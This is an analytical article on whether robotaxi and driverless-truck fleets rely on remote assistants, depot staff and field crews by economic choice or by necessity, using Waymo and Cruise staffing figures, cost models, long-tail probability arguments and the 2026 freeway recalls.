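# Driverless fleets and their human support: design choice or deep constraint?

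## What people still do for a driverless fleet

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that a firm runs commercially with no person on board responsible for driving. Most are robotaxis, which carry passengers around cities, and some are trucks on freight routes. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Many people still support these vehicles by advising them remotely, maintaining their maps, charging and cleaning them, and retrieving them when they get stuck.

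People disagree about why driverless fleets still use human support. If it is a design choice, firms could do without it but keep it because it is cheaper than engineering it away. If it is a deep constraint, the work cannot be done in the open world without people. The usual reason given for such a constraint is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, so that engineers never finish preparing for them. A third possibility is that the law requires human support whatever the machines can do. Different explanations may fit different jobs.

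### Stopping safely and finishing the trip

The automated driving system (ADS) is the on-board hardware and software that does all the real-time driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning the next manoeuvre. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* does not count choosing the destination as part of that work. The article belongs to a set of rules that the DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Engineers build each ADS for an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it should work, so a car built for dry city streets should not drive on a mountain pass in snow.

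When a vehicle cannot carry on, for example because a sensor has failed or fog has taken it outside its domain, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop off the road. It must be able to do this without remote help, because the connection can fail too. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if a remote specialist fails, for any reason, to answer a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi developers Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave similar accounts of what their cars do when the connection drops.

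A car that can stay safe without human help may still need it to finish a trip. If the car stops behind a fallen branch, it may be safe, but its passenger is stuck. A firm can therefore truthfully claim that its cars drive safely without human help even if its service would fail without it. Much of the public argument confuses driving safely without help with running a service without it.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because stopping is sometimes dangerous in itself. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study of fleet operations centres for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a truck travelling at highway speed that stops suddenly to ask for advice.

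### The jobs, one by one

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the ADS, which keeps control of the driving and may accept or reject the advice. Rudin and colleagues classify this assistance by who proposes what. In an approval, the ADS might propose a route around a double-parked van, which the assistant confirms. In an input, the assistant draws the route. In a request, the assistant acts unprompted, for instance by telling the vehicle to pull over and stop. The vehicle has often already stopped before the assistance begins.

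Centres also differ in how they assign work. Some give each assistant a fixed set of vehicles to monitor, so headcount grows with the fleet. In others, assistants take the next request from a queue, which lets each one serve far more cars but with less active oversight. Waymo uses a queue, and its agents do not watch particular cars. They return to a common pool after each exchange, which typically lasts a few seconds.

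The word "advice" is contested. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, divides the human work into six roles (operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer). Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* puts most remote assistants among the deciders, who settle questions the system refers to them but need not notice trouble themselves. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* gives the examples of whether a traffic light is red and whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, which are ordinary parts of driving. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. So although the cars are designed to be able to refuse bad advice, they don't always do so.

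In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. Most American firms rule it out, but Tesla allows it as a last resort, after every other kind of intervention has failed, according to its letter of March 2026. The operator may take over only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at no more than 10 mph. This allows a badly placed car to be moved without waiting for someone to arrive on foot. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of a fast lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

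Rider support staff talk with whoever is in the car. They answer questions, change destinations, deal with medical emergencies and talk to police or firefighters at the scene. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), an interviewee describes a ride on which an excited passenger forgot her seat belt. A remote employee came on the line and reminded her to fasten it so the trip could resume.

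Map upkeep is less visible. Many fleets rely on a stored, centimetre-scale map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which the ADS compares with what it senses. Roads change, so people or software must keep the map current. When a fire or street closure changes a road suddenly, staff can respond more quickly by drawing an avoidance area around it and sending that to the whole fleet. Under the California DMV rules, emergency officials can also set such an area, and the firm must then direct its cars to leave it or stay out.

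Most of the physical work happens at the depot, where vehicles are charged or fuelled, cleaned, inspected and repaired. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Fortune (2026) that people still rotate the tyres and that other firms' workers pull the cables for the chargers. Waymo's list of local jobs also includes electricians, security guards, facilities managers and depot builders. Some tasks are new to the taxi trade. Kaplan and colleagues found that technicians run software start-up procedures and download each car's data, while mechanics look after sensors and computers as well as brakes.

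Firms send field crews to free, tow or reset vehicles on the road. These crews handle problems ranging from flat tyres to serious crashes, and many of their members used to be safety drivers, the employees who sat behind the wheel during testing. Koopman mentions gig workers who come out to close a door that a passenger left ajar. When a car is empty, the firm has no passenger to ask for help, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. Rudin and colleagues conclude that remote centres complement local recovery and maintenance teams and do not replace them.

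### Where the driver's work went

Most of these jobs are pieces of what a taxi driver used to do. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied taxi automation through government occupation data, direct observation, interviews and archives. They looked at the whole system, where earlier research had looked at one part of the work, usually the driving. They found that automating the driving regrouped tasks across the system into new roles, and they name three patterns of change: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. Distributing is the easiest to recognise in the table below, which draws on their 2023 paper.

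| Function | Taxi company | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning, refuelling, start-up | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver | Remote staff and app |
| Helping passengers in the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Dealing with incidents | Driver | Field support agent |
| Collecting fares | Driver | App |
| Matching cars to riders | Dispatch software | App |
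| Remote monitoring and assistance | Nobody | Remote staff |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Some of the work drivers did is no longer done at all, as the row with "Nobody" in the robotaxi column shows. A driver could help a disabled passenger into the seat. Custom-built cars with automatic ramps do part of that job, but an interviewee with experience of such designs doubted that technology could do the rest.

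The 2023 paper describes who does each job, which doesn't establish whether a person has to do it, but Kaplan and colleagues also give their opinions on that question. They think automation may be possible for routine depot work and that firms will weigh its cost against paying a labourer, which closely matches the design-choice reading. They think remote assistance is unlikely ever to disappear, because odd situations on the road are inevitable, though each assistant may cover more cars. The evidence for both judgements is thin and fairly old (thirteen interviewees and eleven rides, all from 2022 and early 2023).

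### How many people, and how often they help

The best staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half of its assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The staff who handle collisions and other complex events were all in the United States.

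That comes to one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, or one hour of an assistant's time for every 340 miles or 34 rides. This is a small fraction of the labour of a driver per car. But keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working forty-hour weeks. Neither number includes the staff at the depots and on the road, and Waymo describes the assistants as a relatively small part of its support staff.

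The headcount is a poor measure of how often cars get help. If each request took half a minute of an assistant's time, seventy people working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles the fleet drove. The true rate could be anywhere below that.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven firms (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) fourteen questions about remote assistance, including one about how often it is used. All seven refused to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging the automated driving system because most requests resolve themselves before a human answers, and it treated the detailed data as a trade secret. May Mobility argued that firms' numbers are not comparable and could mislead. Tesla's published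 letter omits question 1(c).

These reasons have some merit. A firm whose cars request help at the slightest doubt would look worse than one whose cars keep driving when they should ask. But firms could still publish the share of remote assistance sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. Markey also asked for that figure, and no firm published it.

The other replies give almost as little detail about staffing. Tesla named centres in Austin and Palo Alto, Aurora named Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas, and Zoox mentioned multiple American centres, but none of the three gave a headcount. Markey did not ask Baidu or Pony.ai, the large Chinese operators. Waymo's fleet has grown by a third since February, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At February's ratio of assistants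 to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, requests per mile are falling.

### What would tell the readings apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on the choice between the readings, and each has a catch.

- **Whether a machine substitute exists.** If a machine already does a job in daily service somewhere, people are not strictly necessary for that job. The absence of one proves much less, since perhaps nobody has found it worth building. One of the 2023 interviewees imagined cheap kits that would drive parked cars to the charger and through the car wash overnight, which sounds more like an investment decision than a research problem.
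- **Whether help falls when labour is dear.** Firms that keep people because they are cheap should keep fewer of them where wages are high. Remote work muddies this, because a firm facing high wages can move the desk to another country. A depot has to be near its cars, so it makes a cleaner test.
- **What happens when help is cut off.** Here the length of the interruption matters. Cars that pull over safely in the first minute have shown only that they can stop. Whether trips still finish after an hour, and whether the fleet still runs after a month, are harder questions. Zoox watches how busy its assistants are and may reduce the number of robotaxis available when they are stretched, so at least for now its service depends on them.
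- **Whether the need shrinks with experience.** Waymo reports a material fall in requests per mile but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. That is a change in the mix, and it would look the same if other kinds of request had multiplied.

Even a well-measured decline in human help would need careful interpretation, because both camps expect the common problems to be solved first. They disagree about whether the rate then keeps falling towards zero or levels off because rare problems keep occurring. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, predicts that firms will not remove the human driver completely this decade, and probably not in the next. Someone who sees human support as a design choice could accept that forecast, which covers about twenty years of engineering,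 if the reason turned out to be cost.

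## The case that firms use people because they are cheap

On the view that firms keep human support by choice, they do so once people cost less than further fixes to the cars. A firm can reduce its cars' requests for help by paying engineers to fix the causes, but this makes sense only while the next fix costs less than the wages it saves. The amount of help a fleet uses would then depend on prices and would be weak evidence of how good its cars could become.

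### When the next fix costs too much

Remote assistance is the easiest kind of help to count. Let r be the number of requests per mile that a person answers, t the paid hours each one takes, and w the cost of an hour of an assistant's time. Let E(r) be what the firm must spend on engineering to bring the rate down to r, and M the number of miles its cars will drive before it replaces the software. The cost per mile is then:

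C(r) = w × t × r + E(r) / M

As requests for human help become rarer, the wage bill falls and the engineering bill rises. Their total is lowest at the request rate where a small further cut would add as much to the engineering bill as it takes off the wage bill.

The long tail suggests that E climbs steeply. Early fixes deal with things that cars meet every day, such as double-parked vans. A later fix may cost just as much and deal with something that a car meets once in a million miles. Suppose that every halving of the rate costs the same sum, H. No number of halvings reaches zero, and the cheapest rate is:

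r = 1.44 × H / (w × t × M)

Suppose each halving of the request rate costs $20 million, an assistant costs $20 an hour, a request takes 30 seconds and the software lasts for a billion miles, or about five years of driving at Waymo's pace in February 2026. The firm should stop reducing requests at about one every six miles. If it could spread the cost over five billion miles, it should continue to about one every 29 miles. The inputs other than the mileage are guesses, but whatever their values, cheaper labour raises the amount of help worth buying and a bigger fleet lowers the amount worth buying per mile.

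The cheapest level of human support would be zero only if eliminating the last requests for help had a finite cost and the fleet were large enough to recover it. Even then, a firm might assign its engineers to opening new cities instead. It might also keep some requests for safety. Waymo told Senator Markey in its letter that its cars sometimes request more context as an extra layer of safety, even when they could confidently proceed.

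### What Cruise said in 2023

Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi firm Cruise, gave the clearest insider statement of this reasoning three years ago. In October 2023 a Cruise car was involved in a collision that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California withdrew the firm's permits to run driverless cars. The New York Times then reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

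Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces Vogt's reply on Hacker News, an online forum. Vogt wrote that Cruise's cars had remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas, which was low enough that there "isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that human review was useful in some situations. A spokesperson put the rate at one session every four to five miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the cars often opened a session before it was certain that they needed one, such as when roadworks blocked the way. Vogt said that many sessions resolved themselves before a person looked.

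The figures are at least consistent with each other. At an assumed average of 12 mph, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2–4% of that time is between 24 seconds and a minute, a believable length for a session. An assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would have spent 30–80% of a shift in sessions.

Vogt said the spare capacity was deliberate, because a small fleet needs it to handle local bursts of requests. A larger fleet would need fewer assistants per car, as long as requests for help are independent of one another. If four sessions are open on average, a centre needs about eight people, twice the average, to cover nearly all the peaks. If the average is 100, it needs only about 120.

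Vogt had an obvious motive to play down the help, and Cruise never grew large enough to test the claim about scale. Vogt resigned soon afterwards. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and turned to self-driving technology for personal vehicles (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). By then it had lost billions of dollars on Cruise, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

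Some critics at the time thought Cruise's support staff were expensive. DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) used the New York Times's count of 1.5 operations workers per car. It estimated that the car itself cost $90 a day and that an Uber driver earned $144 a day. If the 1.5 workers were paid at the driver's rate, the robotaxi would cost $306 a day, more than twice as much as the driver. If that was typical, the continued use of human support would suggest a deep constraint, because a firm losing that much on labour would get rid of it if it could.

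But the 1.5 workers included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and Vogt expected those numbers to improve with scale as well. Remote help on its own cost much less. Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* reported a few requests an hour and concluded that they did not hurt the commercial case. Three half-minute requests an hour take 90 seconds of a worker's time, which costs 50 cents at $20 an hour.

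### Six cents a mile

A similar calculation is possible for Waymo, whose fleet is still running. In February 2026 its remote assistants worked 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drove. At an assumed $20 an hour, remote assistance costs about six cents a mile, or 59 cents a ride.

The $20 an hour is a guess, but a reasonable one. ZipRecruiter (2026) put average pay across all Waymo jobs in the United States at $18.21 an hour. Overheads would raise the cost, but employing half of the assistants in the Philippines probably lowers it. Even at $40 an hour, the assistants would cost 12 cents a mile, compared with $1.50 a mile for a driver earning $18 an hour, the rate DSHR's Blog used for Uber, at 12 mph.

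At $20 an hour, Waymo's remote assistants cost about $12 million a year. Halving that would save $6 million, enough to employ about 15 engineers at $400,000 each, including overheads. Waymo may well have better uses for those engineers. At 20,000 cars, its target for the end of 2027, the same ratio of assistants to cars would cost about $82 million a year, and halving that would pay for about 100 engineers. So if the cost argument is right, Waymo should work harder on reducing requests as it grows. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen, which fits this, but they would probably have fallen even if some requests could never be removed.

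Waymo could also close its remote centres and send someone out to every car that gets stuck. Fortune (2026) reports that towing a Waymo car can earn a gig worker up to $80. At that price, the six cents a mile spent on remote centres would pay for one tow every 1,360 miles, roughly what a Waymo car drives in a week. The centres pay for themselves if they save each car about one tow a week, before counting stranded passengers and blocked lanes. A firm would still want remote staff even if its cars needed rescuing quite rarely.

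The low cost does not show that requests are rare. If each request takes half a minute, Waymo's staff could answer up to one every 2.8 miles, so they could have kept up with Cruise's 2023 rate of one every four to five miles while busy 57–71% of the time. Waymo's actual rate may be far lower, but its staffing level doesn't show whether it is.

### The rest of the labour bill

People cost a driverless fleet more than six cents a mile, because remote assistants are only a small part of the workforce. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) models the costs of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service, using 27 interviews with experts in operations and regulation, direct observation of commercial services, and archives. In these models, robotaxis were cheaper to operate than taxis, but labour was still a significant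 cost.

In the model, replacing taxis with robotaxis would also cut the number of frontline jobs by 57–76%. Pay would shift upwards, which George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) gives as a reason labour would remain a significant cost.

For the design-choice reading, the most useful result concerns the number of vehicles that each worker looks after. Kaplan and colleagues found that costs are very sensitive to this number when it is low, and that firms reach economies of scale fairly quickly. Simple division shows why. A worker who costs $20 an hour and looks after one car adds $20 to the cost of running that car for an hour. If the worker looks after more cars, the cost per car falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

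| Cars per worker | Labour cost per car, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $2.00 |
| 20 | $1.00 |
| 40 | $0.50 |

Going from one car per worker to two saves $10 an hour per car, while going from 20 to 40 saves 50 cents. A firm therefore gets most of the saving long before it removes its last worker. At that stage it can usually gain more from other changes. In the model, whether robotaxis can compete depends most on how much of the time they are in use and how far they drive in a year. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so it has more to gain from filling its cars than from removing another assistant.

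The model compares costs, so it can't show whether a robotaxi service could run without these workers. It also predates the large fleets of 2026. But it shows that firms can have lower operating costs than taxis while still employing a lot of people, so they can succeed commercially without finding out whether those people are necessary.

### Paying people to shut doors

Robotaxi doors are a simpler case, because engineers already know how to make a car door that closes itself. The Jaguar I-Pace, which Waymo used for its public rides, has doors without motors, and InsideEVs reports that the car will not move unless every door is fully closed. If a passenger leaves one ajar, somebody has to shut it before the car can drive on.

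Waymo pays gig workers to close its cars' doors. In a pilot in Atlanta, DoorDash couriers were offered $6.25, plus $5 once they verified that the door was shut, according to Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors*. Fortune reports payments of up to $24 a door in Los Angeles, where Waymo uses Honk, an app for towing companies. Workers say the job is often inefficient and barely profitable, according to Carscoops.

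If fitting door motors to an existing car cost $1,000 (an assumed figure), Waymo would need to avoid paying for 89 door closings per car in Atlanta to recover that. Waiting for a new model that comes with powered doors is cheaper. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* reported that Waymo and DoorDash have said future vehicles may close their own doors.

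A 30-second remote request costs about 17 cents at $20 an hour, while paying someone to close a car door in Atlanta costs $11.25, about 67 times as much. If the two problems were equally common and equally hard to fix, a firm trying to cut costs would automate door closing first.

### What happens when the price of help changes

If firms decide how much human help to use by its price, cheaper labour should make them less eager to eliminate requests through engineering. In the formula above, halving the wage doubles the rate of requests that minimises cost. Of the seven firms that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas. Cheap labour may be part of the reason, but Waymo says it wants round-the-clock service that matches its global scale. It also keeps the most complex work in the United States and accepts a longer connection delay to the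 Philippines (typically 250 milliseconds each way, against 150 for its American centres).

The other six firms keep their assistants in the United States. Their fleets are smaller, so they would save less by moving the work overseas. Offshoring is therefore only weak evidence for the cost argument. A ban on overseas assistants would provide better evidence, because it would raise Waymo's wage bill without changing its cars. If requests for help per mile then fell faster than before, the higher cost of labor would be the likely cause.

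A power cut that darkened many traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 came closer to such a test. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait for the answer, which usually comes promptly. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their normal volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm.

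Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest. The count includes ordinary traffic delays as well as stops at dark signals.

Confirmations that normally cost a few cents each had helped shut down the service in a whole city. By the end of January, Waymo had a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. It had also added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. So Waymo could reduce this kind of help within six weeks once it had a strong reason to. If a person marks the area, though, Waymo still relies on human help, but pays less for it because one decision replaces many.

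The episode also shows that the simple cost function omits the risk from surges in requests. On a normal day, a request costs the firm only wages. When hundreds of cars send requests at once, the firm also risks losing its service and annoying its regulators, and a larger pool of assistants offers less protection because the requests no longer arrive independently. A careful firm would add that risk to the cost of each request and aim for a lower rate of requests than wages alone would justify.

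### What low wages leave unexplained

The main objection is that low wages can explain how much help a firm buys but can't show that it could manage with none. One firm might be able to eliminate requests for $500 million, while another could never get below one in 1,000 miles, whatever it spent. With help at 17 cents a request, both might stop reducing requests at one in 30 miles, and outsiders couldn't tell which firm was which. Similarly, Vogt's remark explains why Cruise did not try to go much below 2–4%, but not what it would have found if it had.

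If human support is purely a design choice, the cost function E(r) stays finite as r falls to zero, however large it becomes. If human support reflects a deep constraint, E(r) rises without limit as r approaches either zero or some rate above it. Firms with cheap labour stop reducing r well before they reach that part of the curve, so their behaviour provides little evidence about it.

A defender of the design-choice reading can answer that this uncertainty weakens the opposing case just as much. If no firm has had a good reason to pay for removing the last of its human support, the fact that every large fleet still employs people is poor evidence that it must. When help is cheap, a firm could keep its assistants long after its cars had almost stopped needing them. Cruise's cars cost $150,000 to $200,000 each in 2023, according to New York Times figures quoted on DSHR's Blog. At six cents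 a mile, remote assistance would cover its cost if it only saved one $150,000 car every 2.5 million miles.

The defender can also point to the doors and the blackout, where engineers had a remedy available once human help became expensive enough to justify it. But each was a single problem that Waymo could identify and describe. A motor that closes a door doesn't help with a situation that no engineer has thought of, and people who believe in a deep constraint expect cars to keep encountering such situations.

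## The case that open roads cannot be driven without people

The argument for a deep constraint claims that rare situations never run out and that some situations, however common, need a person's judgement. Either claim could be true without the other. If rare situations never run out but a machine can reason its way through nearly all of them, people will have little left to do. Police officers direct traffic every day, but if their gestures always need a human to interpret them, more experience won't help the machine.

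### What the critics argue

Koopman comes closest to holding both claims, arguing that machine learning is vulnerable to edge cases (rare situations missing from the training data) and that robotaxis will need people as long as these keep arising. On this account, engineers could handle 98% of the problem thirty years ago but needed until early 2026 to handle the last 2% on even a single cross-country drive.

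Koopman puts recognising an unfamiliar situation first among the unsolved problems, because a car that fails to do so won't stop or ask for help. One example is wet concrete, which cars from two robotaxi firms failed to recognise because the markings around it did not look enough like those in the training data. People can't rescue a car from every such mistake, since a remote driver might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand what is going wrong. Koopman expects remote drivers to be useful mainly after the car has made itself stable.

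The claim about judgement rests on the kinds of question that remote staff may have to answer. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists several:

- what an ambiguous hand gesture from someone directing traffic means
- when to go at a one-lane bridge where two cars arrive together
- how to get through a construction zone that has just appeared
- when to break a traffic rule to pass an obstruction
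- whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian

A driverless car can injure people if it moves when it should wait for human help. In Cruise's 2023 crash, the car alerted its operations centre but began pulling over without waiting for a reply, and dragged the pedestrian trapped underneath.

People also get these questions wrong. In January 2024 a Waymo car went through a red light on a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently without injury. Koopman thinks cost pressure will inevitably lead firms to have chatbots answer cars' requests. That prediction is a warning about safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a person can do the job.

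Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, said in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2026) that there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars", because remote operators are "babysitting" all of today's driverless cars. She also warned that neural networks are unpredictable, giving the example of a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time.

In March 2026 Cummings drew on the history of military drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports her argument that a slow connection or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths. She told The Deep View that a robotic plane is far easier to build than a robotic car because height gives it extra protection. If drones still need supervisors, cars should need them even more. But this is an argument from history, and armed forces may have other reasons for keeping people in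 charge of weapons.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is less pessimistic. His *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (2022) describes three rides in Cruise cars. One car stopped beside a temporary walkway at a building site and did not respond when its passengers waved from an empty parking spot 30 feet away. They had to walk along the traffic lane to reach it, which Brooks called a mistake no taxi driver would make. A few days earlier, a friend's car had got stuck at an intersection until people came to rescue it. Brooks still expected driverless cars to arrive eventually, and sooner if cities made small changes to their roads.

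None of the three argues that machines could never do the work. Cummings is describing today's cars, and Koopman allows for a major innovation. Arguing that the constraint is deep requires a reason why surprises would never run out, and the mathematics of rare events provides one.

### How slowly surprises run out

Suppose that everything a car encounters belongs to some kind of situation, and rank the kinds from the most common to the rarest. Let the probability of the k-th kind be:

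p(k) = C × k^(−a)

Here a is a number greater than 1, and C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller a means a fatter tail, with more of the total probability in rare kinds.

After n encounters, a fleet has probably seen most kinds with a probability above 1/n and missed most of those below it. The boundary lies where p(k) = 1/n, at rank K = (C × n)^(1/a). The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is roughly the combined probability of all the kinds beyond K:

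C × K^(1−a) / (a − 1)

Substituting for K shows that this chance is proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a). If a = 2, it falls with the square root of n, so driving a hundred times as many miles makes novelty only ten times less likely.

Suppose a firm's fleet grows tenfold and, in time, so does its total experience. With a = 2, each car meets something new 3.2 times less often, but there are ten times as many cars, so the fleet meets new things 3.2 times as often as before. If each one takes a person as long to sort out as before, the firm needs 3.2 times as many people.

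| Value of a | Fall in novelty per mile after 100 times the miles | Rise in total new situations after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 22-fold | 2.2-fold |

The last column stays above 1 for any value of a. So if situations follow this pattern, a fleet that grows in step with its experience needs more people in total but fewer per car.

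If a fleet stopped growing, its total requests would fall, but slowly. With a = 2, it would have to quadruple its experience to halve them. If it had been driving at a steady pace for ten years, that would take another thirty years.

Nobody outside the firms knows the value of a, or whether this is the right curve. If there are only so many kinds of situation, the fleet eventually stops meeting new ones. But the world keeps producing new kinds of vehicle, road layout and human behaviour. If these appear at a steady rate, the rate at which the fleet meets new situations levels off above zero, however far it drives. This is the strongest version of the claim that rare situations never run out, because past driving cannot cover things that did not yet exist.

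A firm could use its own records to estimate how often its cars meet something new, without assuming any particular frequency curve. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of encounter seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a log holds a million encounters and 700 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 0.07%. Outsiders can't make this calculation because the firms keep even their request rates secret.

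Whether new kinds of edge cases keep appearing also depends on what counts as a kind. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, treats edge cases as more than strange objects and uses stop signs as an example, including one on a stick. An engineer who records that sign only as a "stop sign" will find nothing new, while one who also records who is holding it and which traffic it is meant for will constantly find new kinds.

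### Closed lanes and police signals

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed at two ordinary parts of driving, which were staying out of closed freeway lanes and obeying police officers.

Waymo's cars began having trouble with closed lanes in the spring, and in June the company recalled its fleet. For a robotaxi firm, a recall means formally reporting a defect and usually updating the software. Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that a software fault could send cars into closed construction zones at speed. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that several had already driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

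The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another car came up behind police who were holding back freeway traffic. It tried to overtake them and drove briefly on the shoulder before they blocked it.

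On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard". The restriction stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides that year.

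Two more recalls followed within days, and Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had fixed with a software update before filing the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo's only fix was to keep the cars off freeways.

Road crews close some lanes every night, but each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and trucks, so a fix that works for the closures in one month's records may fail on a new layout. The problem's return after the June recall is consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that the first fix was poor. If the next fix works for a year or two across many cities, the simpler explanation will seem more likely.

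The incidents were rare enough that only a large fleet would encounter them. At the pace of February 2026, Waymo's cars would have driven about 23 million miles in those 40 days, or roughly two million per incident. The rate per freeway mile was higher, because the total includes city streets. Still, a firm that tested its cars for a million miles on the same mix of roads would more likely than not have seen no incidents.

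Remote assistance offers little protection when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, because Waymo's assistants mostly answer requests and the car has no reason to send one. This failure worries Koopman most. Waymo responded by shrinking the operational design domain and putting people back in the cars. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists would continue, so for now Waymo needs a human on board to use a Californian freeway.

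Koopman lists reading hand gestures among the jobs for a human, but Waymo dealt with the police-signal fault by changing software. This makes it seem less likely that reading gestures is beyond a machine in principle, though it doesn't show that the cars can now read every gesture.

Some of the help in such cases comes from people who do not work for robotaxi firms. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what happens after a driverless car stops, reviews a series of incidents. In many of them, police or firefighters had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand.

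### Safer than human drivers, with people in support

The fleet that had these failures has a very good crash record. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It found 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. The 82% amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

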